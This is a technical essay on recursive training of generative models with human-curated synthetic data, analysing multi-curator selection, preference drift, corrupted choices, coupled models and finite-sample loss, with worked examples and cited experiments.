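In the large-pool sequential loop, coverage conflicts with independence from the initial model even without the requirement of symmetry, which this loop always meets. Full coverage requires at least two outputs to survive, one from each side. Outputs survive together only if they tie for the highest sum, and the ratio between tied outputs never changes. If A and B tie and A starts out twice as common as B, it stays twice as common, so the end point depends on the initial model.

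*The Alignment Game* claims more broadly in its abstract that no recursive curation mechanism based on the Bradley-Terry rule can have all three properties. Whether this is true depends on what counts as such a mechanism, because the argument about ties fails when the curator is drawn at random.

### Two regions and the leakage between them

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, analyse random selection, which they call pluralistic curation. They consider two separate regions of outputs, one where $r_1$ is within a small $\varepsilon$ of its maximum and one where $r_2$ is within $\varepsilon$ of its maximum. They mainly ask how the probability eventually divides between the two regions.

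The first assumption is that, in every round, everything outside the regions has a curation weight below some fixed number less than one. The share of outputs outside the regions then shrinks at least exponentially. This is a strong assumption because it depends on how the loop evolves as well as on the rewards. In an early round, when most outputs are poor, even a mediocre output can have a weight above one. For the long-run result, the assumption only has to hold from some round onwards.

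A good compromise can violate the condition permanently. In the example with A, B and C, random selection eliminated C because both curators gave it only 2. If both had given it 2.5, its weight would have been 1.16 when A and B shared the output equally, so it would have spread. Falahati and colleagues treat such a compromise as an additional region that the analysis must include.

Leakage occurs when a curator selects outputs from the other curator's region. The leakage factor $\kappa_1$ limits how strongly the first curator's selection boosts outputs in the second region compared with outputs in its own, and $\kappa_2$ does the same for the second curator. If each curator's reward is constant within each region and differs by $\Delta$ between the two regions, the leakage factor is $e^{-\Delta}$, so a difference of 2.3 gives a factor of about 0.1.

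Let $a$ be the first region's share once nothing remains outside. When the first curator selects, its region gets at least $a/(a+\kappa_1(1-a))$ of the picks. Even if the second curator never picks from that region, its share in the next round is at least

$$q\cdot\frac{a}{a+\kappa_1(1-a)}$$

This is larger than $a$ whenever $a$ is below $(q-\kappa_1)/(1-\kappa_1)$, so the share can't settle below that value. The same argument for the second region gives an upper limit:

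$$\frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1} \;\le\; a_\infty \;\le\; \frac{q}{1-\kappa_2}$$

With $q = 0.7$ and both leakage factors at 0.1, the limits are $0.6/0.9$ and $0.7/0.9$, so the first region keeps between 67 and 78 per cent. As leakage goes to zero, both limits approach $q$.

If the rewards are constant within each region, we can solve for the fixed point exactly:

$$a_\infty = \frac{q}{1-\kappa_2} - \frac{(1-q)\,\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1}$$

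as long as this lies between 0 and 1. In the example, the first region settles at 74.4 per cent.

| First curator's share of selections | Guaranteed range, leakage 0.1 | Exact share, leakage 0.1 | Exact share, leakage 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0–11% | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| 30% | 22–33% | 25.6% | 29.6% |
| 50% | 44–56% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 67–78% | 74.4% | 70.4% |
| 90% | 89–100% | 98.9% | 90.8% |

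*(Very large pools; rewards constant within each region.)*

Leakage leaves the smaller group with a lower share of the output than of the selections. With a factor of 0.1, raters who make 10 per cent of the selections end up with 1.1 per cent of the output, and a group that makes less than about 9 per cent ends up with nothing. The majority occasionally picks from the smaller group's region, but these picks don't make up for the probability that its many other selections take away from that region.

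Exaggerating a preference has a limited effect here. If the first curator in the 70 per cent case selected so strictly that $\kappa_1$ fell to zero, its region would gain only 3.3 percentage points. In the sequential loop, however, exaggeration could change which output survived.

### Small pools favour the majority

All of these figures assume a very large pool. With pools of two, choosing between curators at random doesn't preserve variety. With $q = 0.7$ and leakage factors of 0.1 again, suppose a pool contains one output from each region. The first curator picks the first region's output 91 per cent of the time, and the second curator picks it 9 per cent of the time. On average, it is picked 66 per cent of the time. That figure stays the same however rare the second region becomes, so the second region's share shrinks in every round until it disappears.

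When the minority's curator chooses from a larger pool, a single rare output can beat many common ones, which gives it a much larger boost than the factor of two possible with pairs. The second region's long-run share is therefore 1.3 per cent with pools of four, 20 per cent with pools of eight and 25.6 per cent with very large pools. Even with extremely strong preferences and no leakage, a minority can recover once its outputs are rare only if it makes more than $1/K$ of the selections, where $K$ is the pool size, or more than a quarter for Midjourney's four images.

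Falahati and colleagues prove that the large-pool formula becomes accurate within the two regions as $K$ grows, with an error of order $\sqrt{\log K/K}$. They note that the decay outside the regions needs a separate condition when pools are finite. They tested pools of 16 to 1,024 candidates, and the curves nearly coincided from 256 upwards. They didn't test the pairs and small sets that people usually compare.

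### Which property random selection gives up

When both curators are equally likely to be chosen, random selection gives them symmetric influence, because swapping their rewards doesn't change the formula. It also has full coverage if leakage is low enough. However, the outcome usually depends on where the loop starts.

The reason is the same as for ties under a single reward. Falahati and colleagues prove that if both rewards are constant within each region, the relative frequencies of outputs inside a region never change. Suppose the first region contains two kinds of landscape picture, and the initial model produces one nine times as often as the other. Selection can change the total share of landscapes, but the ratio stays at nine to one. If $q$ isn't one half, the loop also lacks symmetric influence, because the curator who makes more selections has more influence.

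An exception occurs when each region contains only one output and both curators have equal chances and equally strong preferences. Every initial model that can produce both outputs then leads to a 50/50 split, so the loop has full coverage, symmetric influence and independence from the initial model. Because this loop uses the Bradley-Terry rule in every selection, the impossibility theorem can't apply to all recursive Bradley-Terry curation. The theorem has to be limited to mechanisms such as the sequential one, in which both curators filter the same data in turn.

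### The bargaining interpretation

Falahati and colleagues also interpret the long-run split as a bargain. In John Nash's theory of bargaining, each party has a disagreement point, which is what it gets without a deal. The weighted Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over those points, with each gain raised to a power set by the party's bargaining weight.

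Here the possible agreements are mixtures that put a share $\alpha$ on the first region and $1-\alpha$ on the second. Each curator's disagreement point is the average reward it would get if the model produced only outputs from the other's region. The first curator's gain is then proportional to $\alpha$ and the second's to $1-\alpha$. With bargaining weights $q$ and $1-q$, the solution maximises

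$$\alpha^q(1-\alpha)^{1-q}$$

Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives $q/\alpha = (1-q)/(1-\alpha)$, so $\alpha = q$. The loop also ends at $\alpha = q$ if leakage vanishes and the rewards are constant within each region.

With leakage, the match is approximate. At $q = 0.7$ and leakage factors of 0.1, the loop puts 74.4 per cent on the first region, while the bargaining solution puts 70 per cent there. Falahati and colleagues measured the difference by running the large-pool formula with reward peaks at several distances. The typical gap between the split and $q$ was about 13 percentage points when the peaks were 1 unit apart, and less than one point when they were 2 or more units apart.

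A more serious limit is that the theorem considers only mixtures of the two regions. In the example with A, B and C, random selection gives each curator an average reward of 1.5, but both would prefer always producing C, which would give each of them 2. A Nash bargain over all possible outputs would never result in the A–B mixture when C was available. The sequential loop ends up producing only C. The random loop preserves variety, but leaves both curators worse off on average than C would. That variety may still be worth having if people want different things for different purposes, but the average rewards don't measure this.

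### Experiments with several rewards

In the simplest test, Falahati and colleagues used points in the plane and two rewards that peaked at different places. With random selection, the points were still in two clusters after 50 rounds, while a single reward left only one. When they moved the peaks to about 2 apart, the clusters merged into a compromise between the two. This was an easy case for preserving both clusters, because the learner could represent exactly two after the first ten rounds.

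They then repeated Ferbach and colleagues' CIFAR-10 setup for 25 rounds, with one to five target classes. Each reward was proportional to a classifier's probability for one class. They measured variety by the entropy of the classes, which is 0 if all pictures belong to one class and 2.30 if all ten are equally common.

| Rewards and shares of selections | Class entropy | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
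| One reward | 0.03 | 100.0 |
| Two, 30/70 | 0.04 | 83.2 |
| Two, 40/60 | 0.79 | 80.2 |
| Two, 50/50 | 1.10 | 77.6 |
| Three, equal | 1.36 | 64.2 |
| Five, equal | 1.69 | 35.9 |

More rewards produced more variety and a better FID. This is partly due to the design, since a curator that rewards five of the ten classes will keep more of the original distribution than one that rewards a single class.

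The 30/70 result is hard to reconcile with the theory, because the loop protected a 30 per cent minority much less than the large-pool formula predicts. The entropy would have been 0.61 if the two classes had settled at 30 and 70 per cent, but the loop collapsed almost completely. Very small pools could cause this, but the pools here probably had a size of 20, and at that size an ideal learner would preserve both classes if preferences were as strong as in Ferbach and colleagues' aeroplane run.

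In another CIFAR-10 experiment, the rewards came from three networks trained to predict which pictures people like. The final FID was roughly 60 to 72 with one network, 52 to 58 with two and 44 with all three. The variance of a reward stayed high mainly when that reward was used in the selection. Adding curators therefore preserved the kinds of variety on which those curators disagreed, but had little effect on other kinds.

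The last experiment most closely resembled training an assistant. In each of 30 rounds, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, wrote 500 responses and trained on a selection of them. One reward model scored helpfulness and another scored safety. Selecting for only one of these qualities made the responses worse on the other. Choosing between the two reward models at random, with equal chances, kept both scores competitive. It also kept the wording more varied, with about 60 per cent of word pairs distinct, compared with 47 to 49 per cent for either reward alone.

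This is useful evidence that mixing rewards can limit the damage from each. It is a less direct test of the two-region theory, because a response can be both helpful and safe. If such responses are common enough, selecting for the two qualities in turn could also preserve both.

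## Curators that change, are corrupted or serve several models

The theorem that a purely synthetic loop converges to the curator's favourite outputs assumes that users' preferences never change, that their choices are sincere, and that the model trains on no other model's output. None of these assumptions holds reliably on the open web, where people get used to what they see, some choices are careless or dishonest, and scraped datasets contain pictures from many generators. Letting users choose the training data therefore may not align a model with them.

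Three problems weaken the claim that curation aligns a model with its users. If users' preferences drift, the model may end up matching its users only because they have changed. If choices are corrupted, the loop may follow the corrupted choices instead of what users want. If two models train on each other's output, extra curation can lower the reward it was meant to raise.

### Users who drift towards the model

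Wei and colleagues cite research in which people who wrote with a biased AI assistant later shifted their own opinions on the topic. They model what happens when such people also choose the training data. Every output $x$ has a vector of features $\varphi(x)$ of length 1, such as how strongly a picture resembles each of ten classes. A vector $w_t$, of length at most 1, describes what users like in round $t$, and the reward is the inner product $r_t(x) = \langle w_t, \varphi(x)\rangle$, which lies between $-1$ and 1. Users choose by Luce's rule as before, with the reward multiplied by $\tau$, the sharpness of their choices. The model and the users then change together:

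$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-s)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + s\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x)$$

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$$

The first equation is the usual mixed loop, except that the curation weight $H_t$ now depends on the users' current tastes. In the second, $\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$ is the average of the features over the new model's outputs, and $\beta$ sets how quickly tastes move towards it.

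Suppose a model has two possible outputs, A and B, with no features in common, and starts by producing A 80 per cent of the time. Users at first prefer B, with a reward of 0.7 for B and 0.3 for A. The table shows this loop without reference data, for a very large pool, $\tau = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$.

| Round | Share of A if tastes stay fixed | Share of A if tastes drift | A's reward minus B's if tastes drift |
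|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | −0.40 |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | −0.14 |
| 2 | 64% | 70% | +0.02 |
| 3 | 55% | 70% | +0.14 |
| 5 | 35% | 77% | +0.33 |
| 10 | 7% | 98% | +0.78 |

B takes over if users' tastes stay fixed, but if their tastes drift, they see so much of A that they come to prefer it by round 2, and their choices then eliminate B. Both loops end with users getting their favourite output. In the loop with drifting tastes, however, the average reward rises from 0.38 to 1 when measured by users' current tastes and falls from 0.38 to 0.30 when measured by their original tastes. Whether this counts as alignment depends on whether one treats the current or the original tastes as the true value $u$, and the equations don't determine that choice.

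The model also assumes that seeing more of something only makes users like it more, but users who got bored of A would push the loop in the opposite direction.

### As many end points as outputs

Without reference data, the coupled loop has at least as many end points as there are outputs. Theorem 3.2 of Wei and colleagues shows that if the model produces only one output and the users' tastes match its features exactly, neither the model nor the tastes change again. This holds for every output, including one that users originally disliked.

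Theorem 3.3 shows that the loop converges to one of these end points if it starts close enough, provided that no other output has the same features. If two outputs share their features, users can't tell them apart, and every mixture of the two is an end point. The theorem requires a very large initial advantage, although the paper's abstract says only that an output with an initial advantage eventually dominates. For ten classes with no features in common and $\tau = 1$, one class must already make up more than 87.5 per cent of the output if the pool is very large, or about 95 per cent if users choose between two outputs at a time. The users' tastes must also start close to that class.

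Experiments suggest that the loop locks in even when it starts much further from the state it ends in. The purely synthetic CIFAR-10 run began with roughly equal classes and ended with almost nothing but aeroplanes. A run whose users initially preferred cats moved towards cats in the same way.

These runs were much slower than the theory predicts, though. They used $\tau = 5$, at which an ideal learner with a very large pool would produce 94 per cent aeroplanes after a single round. A flow-matching model took up to 20 rounds to pass 95 per cent, and a diffusion model reached only 58 to 59 per cent after ten rounds in each of three independent runs. Wei and colleagues attribute the diffusion model's slower progress to its deteriorating images, which the classifier recognised less confidently. The selection step may also have been weaker than the formula assumes, because they kept half of the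 candidates in each round, which can at most double a class's share if each candidate can be kept only once.

### What the uniqueness proof demands

With enough reference data, the initial tastes stop mattering. Theorem 3.9 guarantees a single equilibrium, which the loop reaches from any starting model and any starting tastes, if

$$s\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}), \qquad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

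The constant $L_p$ limits how much one selection can magnify a difference between two models, and $L_w$ limits how much a difference in tastes can change what users select. The factor of 2 appears because a change in the model can move its average features by up to twice the size of that change. The drift rate $\beta$ affects how fast the loop converges but does not appear in the condition.

At $\tau = 1$, $L_p$ is about 139 and $L_w$ about 109. The condition for fixed preferences, which uses only $L_p$, would allow a synthetic share of up to 0.72 per cent. When preferences drift, the limit falls to 0.28 per cent, or 28 synthetic examples in a training set of 10,000. At the sharpness used in the experiments, the limit with drift is about one part in ten billion.

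These limits are far stricter than necessary. With a very large pool and fixed tastes, one selection magnifies a difference between models by at most $e^{2\tau}$, which is 7.4 at $\tau = 1$ rather than 139. Solving the equations directly for the two outputs above, with a 50/50 reference, gives a single equilibrium for every synthetic share up to two thirds. Above two thirds, drift can sustain an uneven split. At $s = 0.7$, the loop can settle at about 65 per cent A or about 65 per cent B, depending on where it starts.

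### Steady at half synthetic data

In the CIFAR-10 run with $s = 0.5$, aeroplanes rose to about 50 per cent of the output and stayed there, although the synthetic share was billions of times larger than the theorem's limit. A loop can settle at one of several equilibria, so this result doesn't show that half real data is enough for a unique equilibrium.

For ten classes with no features in common, an even reference and a very large pool, the equations at $\tau = 5$ and $s = 0.5$ have an equilibrium in which every class makes up 10 per cent. They also have ten others, in each of which a different class makes up about 50 per cent and the remaining nine about 5.5 per cent each. Users who start out loving aeroplanes, for example, end up with half aeroplanes. These lopsided equilibria disappear only when the synthetic share falls below about 43 per cent. They exist because tastes drift, whereas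 with fixed preferences and an infinite pool, Zhao and colleagues' theorem gives one end point for any positive share of suitable reference data.

In the image experiments with reference data, Wei and colleagues compared different starting tastes only at $s = 0.1$. The runs ended with similar, nearly even class proportions, which they present as support for uniqueness. But at this setting 90 per cent of the data is real and evenly divided, so each class must make up between 9 and 19 per cent of a perfect learner's output whatever the users choose, and the runs could not have differed much.

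The experiments also hardly tested drift, since with $\beta = 0.01$, 82 per cent of the users' original taste vector remains after 20 rounds. A purely synthetic run with $\beta = 0.3$ is more informative. Users' tastes quickly moved towards the mix of classes they were seeing, which weakened their preference for aeroplanes. But aeroplanes still gradually accumulated and tastes shifted back towards them, so the loop still locked in, but later.

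The text experiments used GPT-2 and news items on four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 5,000 texts and simulated users kept 2,500. When the users initially preferred sports and the model trained only on synthetic data, sports made up more than 90 per cent of the output by round 10. Science and technology came to dominate in the same way when users initially preferred it. Using a smaller share of synthetic data stabilised the mix of topics, although the proportions kept fluctuating. Unlike the theory's perfect learner, GPT-2 did not produce the four topics equally often even when it trained only on human news divided evenly among them.

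### Choosing the reference data

Wei and colleagues also propose a way to choose the cheapest reference data that lets particular kinds of output survive. The developer sets a minimum share $\theta$ for each protected kind and a price for collecting each kind of example. The method assumes the worst case, in which users never select protected outputs. If the kinds share no features, each protected kind must make up at least $\theta/(1-s)$ of the reference data. A linear program finds the cheapest reference mix that meets the requirements for each value of $s$, and a search over $s$ then finds the cheapest combination of $s$ and mix.

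In the CIFAR-10 test, frogs, horses, ships and trucks each had to make up at least 8 per cent of the output. Their pictures cost 25 to 30 units each, compared with 1 for aeroplanes and cars. Each training set contained 5,000 pictures, so the method essentially bought 400 real pictures (8 per cent) of each of these four classes and filled almost all of the rest with synthetic ones.

| Reference data | Synthetic share | Cost per round | Lowest protected class at round 20 |
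|---|---|---|---|
| All classes equally | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| All classes equally | 20% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Designed by the method | 67% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The designed mix and the even mix both met the target, but the designed mix did so at two thirds of the cost. The paper states this guarantee under the same strict condition as the uniqueness theorem, but the guarantee does not depend on that theorem. The protected pictures are in the training set every round, so a perfect learner reproduces them no matter how tastes change or how many equilibria there are.

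An imperfect learner may not reach the target. On the news task, the target was for 15 per cent of the output to be world news. GPT-2 had produced only about 37.5 per cent as much world news as the theory predicted, so Wei and colleagues raised the target in the linear program to 40 per cent. The resulting training sets were 40 per cent human-written world news, and 14.0 per cent of the model's output was world news. An even reference with the same 10 per cent synthetic share gave 12 per cent world news and cost a quarter less.

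### Choices that don't reflect what users want

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* allows some choices to be insincere, so that a fraction of them follows a second reward $\tilde r$ instead of the users' own reward $r$. Mathematically, this is the loop with randomly drawn curators, except that one of the two curators does not represent anyone the model is meant to serve.

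Whether the average of $e^r$ is guaranteed to rise depends on the covariance between $e^r$ and $e^{\tilde r}$ over the model's current outputs. If the covariance is positive, the average still rises, because the corrupted choices tend to favour outputs that users like. Random clicks contribute zero covariance, so they slow the rise but do not reverse it. If the covariance is negative, improvement is no longer guaranteed, and the reward may oscillate or move away from its maximum.

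Because the model's outputs change, the covariance can change sign during the loop. For example, both kinds of chooser might prefer sharp pictures but disagree about what the pictures should show. Early on, their shared dislike of blurry pictures may dominate, and the corrupted choices do no visible harm. Once nearly all the pictures are sharp, selection depends on what they show, which the choosers disagree about.

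Adding real data does not restore the guarantee. When the covariance is negative, the proven lower bound on the reward falls below the reward's value on the real data. This does not prove that the reward itself falls, but the paper concludes that real data alone is not a sufficient defence. Real data still limits the damage in proportion to its share of the training data, whoever the curator is.

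### Two models that train on each other

*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models with different users. In each round, each model trains on a mixture of real data, uncurated synthetic data and curated synthetic data, and some of the synthetic data comes from the other model. The models might be two image generators that scrape the same websites, or a captioning model and an image model that train on each other's outputs.

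The pair is stable when retraining changes neither model. Let $a$ be the most that the first model's retrained parameters can move for each unit by which the current pair of models moves, and let $b$ be the same for the second model. In these terms, the convergence condition is

$$\kappa = \max\left(\frac{2a+b}{1-a},\ \frac{a+2b}{1-b},\ a+b\right) < 1$$

The distance to the stable pair then shrinks by at least the factor $\kappa$ in every round, whether the models update together or in turn. For two equally sensitive models, the condition is that $a$ and $b$ are below one quarter. If the models always update together, $a + b < 1$ is enough. A larger share of real data lowers $a$ and $b$ because each training set depends less on the current models. The pair therefore converges if both models use enough real data. The proof requires loss functions with a single, well-defined minimum, which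 neural networks do not have.

Now suppose that the first model's developer adds more curated data, so that its share $h$ of the training set grows. Alignment $J_1$ is the average reward, by the first model's users, of its outputs on a fixed set of test inputs. At the stable pair, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial h} = \frac{1}{1-h}\,\langle g_1,\ S_1 d\rangle$$

Here $d$ is the direction in which the curated data pull the first model's parameters, and $g_1$ is the direction that would raise its reward fastest. The matrix $S_1$ converts the initial pull into the final shift, after the second model has changed in response and the first has changed in response to that. Zhang and colleagues call this effect self-influence. Cross-influence is the effect of the same extra curation on the second model's alignment, $\langle g_2, S_2 C d\rangle/(1-h)$, where $C$ converts a change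 in the first model into a pull on the second.

When a single model's curators select by the same reward that the test measures, $d$ and $g_1$ nearly coincide, and more curation helps. With two models, the pull $d$ can point the wrong way because some of the curated data comes from a model whose users want something else. Even when $d$ points the right way, $S_1$ can reverse it.

### How a helpful pull can reverse

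A small linear example shows how the reversal works. Suppose captions have two qualities, accuracy and detail, and users of the captioning model care only about accuracy. They tend to select accurate but short captions, so more curation raises accuracy by 1 and lowers detail by 1. An image model then trains on the captions, and each lost unit of detail makes its pictures 1.5 units less faithful. When the captioning model trains on these pictures, it loses 1.5 units of accuracy. Curation therefore seems to have raised accuracy by 1 after the first round, but from the second round on, accuracy stays half a unit below where it started.

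Zhang and colleagues get the same figure, $-1/2$, from an example with different numbers, but their loop would never reach the stable pair. The combined effect of the two models has an eigenvalue of about $-1.64$, so deviations from the stable pair grow. The caption example above has the same structure but settles.

Both examples violate the condition $\kappa < 1$. In linear systems of this kind, $\kappa < 1$ forces the other model's reaction to be weak. That reaction can then reverse the effect of curation only if the cosine of the angle between $d$ and $g_1$ is below about 0.07, which means that the curated data had almost nothing to do with the reward. In both examples, the cosine is 0.71. Reversing a clearly helpful pull therefore requires stronger coupling than the convergence theorem covers, although the two models may still converge.

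Zhang and colleagues also give a general condition that rules out a reversal, based on this cosine and on how strongly $S_1$ distorts directions. They prove that, as long as both models use enough real data to converge, each model's alignment differs from what purely real data would give by at most a constant times its share of synthetic data. Real data therefore limits both the harm from backfiring and the benefit of curation.

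### Where more curation lowered the reward

The first test used two Gaussian models with 24 parameters each, for which the exact answer is known. At every coupling strength, the curated data initially pulled both models towards higher reward. With a weak coupling of 0.2, extra curation of the first model raised both models' rewards. At 0.9, it still raised the first model's reward but lowered the second's. In this test, only the effect on the second model reversed, so the first model's developer would have seen nothing wrong.

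The second test used two diffusion models on CIFAR-10. The first model's users preferred warm colours and the second's preferred cool ones. Each training set was initially half real and half curated. Zhang and colleagues then added 2,000 curated pictures to the first model's 8,000 training pictures per round, which raised its curated share from 50 to 60 per cent, and compared the results after 54 rounds.

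The outcome depended on how much of the curated data came from the other model. When at most 30 per cent of the first model's curated pictures came from the second, extra curation raised the first model's reward. In one setting with a larger share, extra curation lowered the first model's reward and raised that of the second, whose users had the opposite taste. When 70 per cent of the first model's curated pictures came from the second and 80 per cent of the second's came from the first, extra curation made little difference. Neither model could consistently produce pictures that its own users liked, and both ended up with colours close to those of the real data.

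This is direct evidence that curation can backfire, but the experiment's design made that likely, because the two preferences were opposites and the extra pictures also reduced the share of real pictures in the first model's data from 50 to 40 per cent. A high reward also did not guarantee good pictures, since the easiest way to get one was to fill the picture with a single colour. In some settings where extra curation raised the first model's reward, a growing number of pictures became blurry, nearly uniform patches with no recognisable object.

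A third test, with two copies of the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, shows that a developer might not notice the influence of another model. One copy summarised long news articles and the other paraphrased short texts. Zhang and colleagues trained each copy on curated data from the other and no real data. Each model's reward hardly changed on its own task but rose on the other's kind of text, which its training data had contained. A test set of only long articles therefore could not detect the change in how the summariser handled short texts.

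## Finite samples and the learner's own biases

Most of the convergence theorems assume that the model trains on unlimited data and copies its training distribution exactly. In practice, each round keeps a limited number of outputs, and the network copies their distribution imperfectly. When samples are small, some outputs are lost by chance, including good ones. Imperfect copying can bring some of them back, but it also shifts the model's outputs in ways that no curator chose.

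### Losing outputs by chance

An output with probability $p$ is missing from $n$ independent samples with probability $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. Ferbach and colleagues' CIFAR-10 loop kept 2,500 pictures per round. An output with probability 0.001 is missing from a sample of that size about 8 per cent of the time, and one with probability 0.0001 about 78 per cent of the time. If the learner copies its data exactly, it can never produce a missing output again.

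The risk that an output disappears grows over the rounds, because an output that survives may have only one or two copies left. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* gives an upper bound on this risk in unfiltered loops. If an output has $\lambda$ expected copies in the first sample, the chance that it has disappeared after $k$ rounds is at most $e^{-\lambda g_k}$, where $g_1 = 1$ and $g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}$. For rare outputs, the true probability is close to this bound.

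| Expected copies in the first sample | Lost after 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 78% | 92% | 96% | over 99% |
| 2.5 | 8% | 46% | 65% | 95% |
| 25 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 61% |

Selection speeds up the loss of rare outputs by shrinking the sample. The CIFAR-10 model generated 50,000 pictures per round, so an output with probability 0.001 had 50 expected copies before selection and 2.5 after it, if the curator was neutral towards it. A curation weight of 0.3 would reduce the expected copies after selection to 0.75 and raise the chance of losing the output in that round to 47 per cent.

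A high curation weight protects an output only if the model generates it. An output with probability one in a million is missing from the 50,000 candidates 95 per cent of the time, and the curator can't restore it. In Theorem 2.1, the loop converges to the best outputs that the initial model could produce, but a finite loop with exact copying can converge only to outputs that it has drawn and not since lost.

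Theorem 2.1 preserves the original proportions of equally good outputs, but in a finite loop these proportions also drift at random. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compares this drift to the Wright-Fisher model in population genetics, in which each generation is a random sample of the last. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, measures variety as the chance that two random outputs differ. Without selection, each round that keeps $n$ outputs multiplies this chance by $1 - 1/n$ on average. The chance halves in about 1,700 rounds when $n$ is 2,500, and in about 35,000 rounds when $n$ is 50,000. Rare outputs can therefore disappear long before overall variety falls much.

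Reference data can bring lost outputs back. Gilestro finds that in an unfiltered loop with $m$ real samples per round and many more synthetic ones, variety settles at about $2m/(2m+1)$ of its level in the real data. Ten real samples per round are enough to keep 95 per cent of that variety, however large the synthetic sample is. Rare outputs need far more real samples, since an output that makes up one in 10,000 of the real data appears in a batch of 10,000 only 63 per cent of the time. The rule holds only when there is no curator. When a curator selects against an output, the share of reference data matters again, because selection acts on all the synthetic data in every round.

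### Outputs that were never in the data

Neural networks generalise, meaning they give some probability to outputs absent from their training data. Gilestro measured this by running small networks through the same loop and comparing them with exact copying. Two kinds of sequence-generating network spread probability onto unseen sequences and lost variety more slowly than chance alone would predict, but they also kept producing spurious sequences. An image autoencoder instead concentrated on its most common outputs. When it trained only on digit images it had generated, its output fell from thirty kinds of digit to one within fifteen rounds. With about 10 per cent real digits in each round, it kept all thirty.

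Generalisation changes the meaning of the claim that the loop's limit lies within the initial model's support, the set of outputs with positive probability. Language models usually compute probabilities with softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero. Every text of limited length is then in the support, so the theorem's best output is the best text that anyone could write. This is formally correct but is little help in predicting where a real loop will end up. No loop draws enough samples to find a text with probability $10^{-30}$, and many developers cut off improbable tokens during sampling, which sets their probabilities to exactly zero.

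In practice, a curator can select only outputs that the model has a realistic chance of generating, but retraining can add to these. Suppose a learner always puts 1 per cent of its probability on outputs drawn from a fixed prior, and a lost output makes up 0.1 per cent of that prior. The model then generates that output with probability one in 100,000, so it appears at least once among 50,000 candidates in 39 per cent of rounds. A curator who likes the output can then make it common again by selecting it.

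Training on selected outputs may also raise the probability of similar ones that the model has never generated, so later candidates can be better than all the earlier ones. A learner that only reproduces its training examples can't improve in this way, and generalisation doesn't guarantee improvement. In Amin and colleagues' Python experiment, filtering alone didn't increase the number of training problems the model could solve.

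### Drift towards the learner's prior

Cognitive scientists studied the effect of learners' biases long before language models trained on their own output. In iterated learning, each person learns a language from someone who learned it in the same way. Griffiths and Kalish analysed chains of ideal learners in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (2007). Each learner starts with the same prior, a probability for every possible language. It hears some utterances, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, draws a language at random according to the updated probabilities, and uses it to produce utterances for the next learner.

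They proved that the probability of a learner speaking a given language converges to that language's prior probability. The first learner's data have no influence in the long run, provided that the chain can move between all the languages. The amount of data passed on affects only how fast this convergence happens. The chain converges to the prior because it alternates between drawing data given a language and drawing a language given data. This is Gibbs sampling, a standard method for sampling from a joint distribution, and in this joint distribution the languages are distributed according to the prior.

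Suppose there are two writing styles, plain and ornate, and the prior probability of plain is 80 per cent. Each learner sees one sentence, which matches its writer's style 90 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a plain writer's pupil becomes ornate 9.4 per cent of the time, and an ornate writer's pupil becomes plain 37.4 per cent of the time. The long-run share of plain writers is $37.4/(37.4+9.4)$, or 80 per cent. If the first writer is ornate, the writer five generations later has a 77 per cent chance of being plain.

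The outcome changes if learners adopt the most probable style instead of drawing one at random. With the same prior, each learner adopts the style of the sentence it saw, and the chain spends half its time in each style. If the prior for plain is 95 per cent, one ornate sentence doesn't outweigh it, and every learner writes plainly. Griffiths and Kalish show that the result for such learners depends on both the prior and the information passed on.

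A self-consuming loop most resembles such a chain when the developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same base model each round, because each learner then starts with the same biases. Even then, the match is loose. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

### When the curator outweighs the learner

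In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) extend iterated learning with a filter that rules out some hypotheses. They assume that learners adopt the most probable hypothesis, and conclude that the chain converges to a peak of the prior among the hypotheses the filter allows. Their conclusion can't hold as generally as they state it, because the learners who adopt the style of a single sentence never converge. But it describes a plausible division of influence, in which the curator decides what is acceptable and the learner's bias determines which acceptable option prevails.

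With graded rewards, the outcome depends on the strengths of the curator's selection and the learner's prior. A loop whose learner gives 90 per cent weight to the selected data and 10 per cent to a fixed prior is mathematically the same as a mixed loop with a synthetic share of 0.9 and the prior as reference data. Suppose the curator prefers output A to output B, but the prior gives A a probability of only 1 per cent.

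| A's lead in reward | Long-run share of A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 46% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 3 | 90% |

*(Very large pools and unlimited data.)*

The learner's prior mostly determines the outcome when the lead is below about 0.1, and the curator does when it is larger. At a lead of about 0.1, one round of selection multiplies A's odds by just enough to offset the learner's bias.

Some biases multiply probabilities instead of mixing in a prior. If training makes irregular verb forms 10 per cent less common relative to regular ones in each round, the effect is the same as adding another curator who slightly prefers regular forms. The preferences add up, as they do when curators select in sequence. A curator can preserve irregular forms by preferring them more strongly than training disfavours them, but if the curator is indifferent, even a tiny bias eventually eliminates them.

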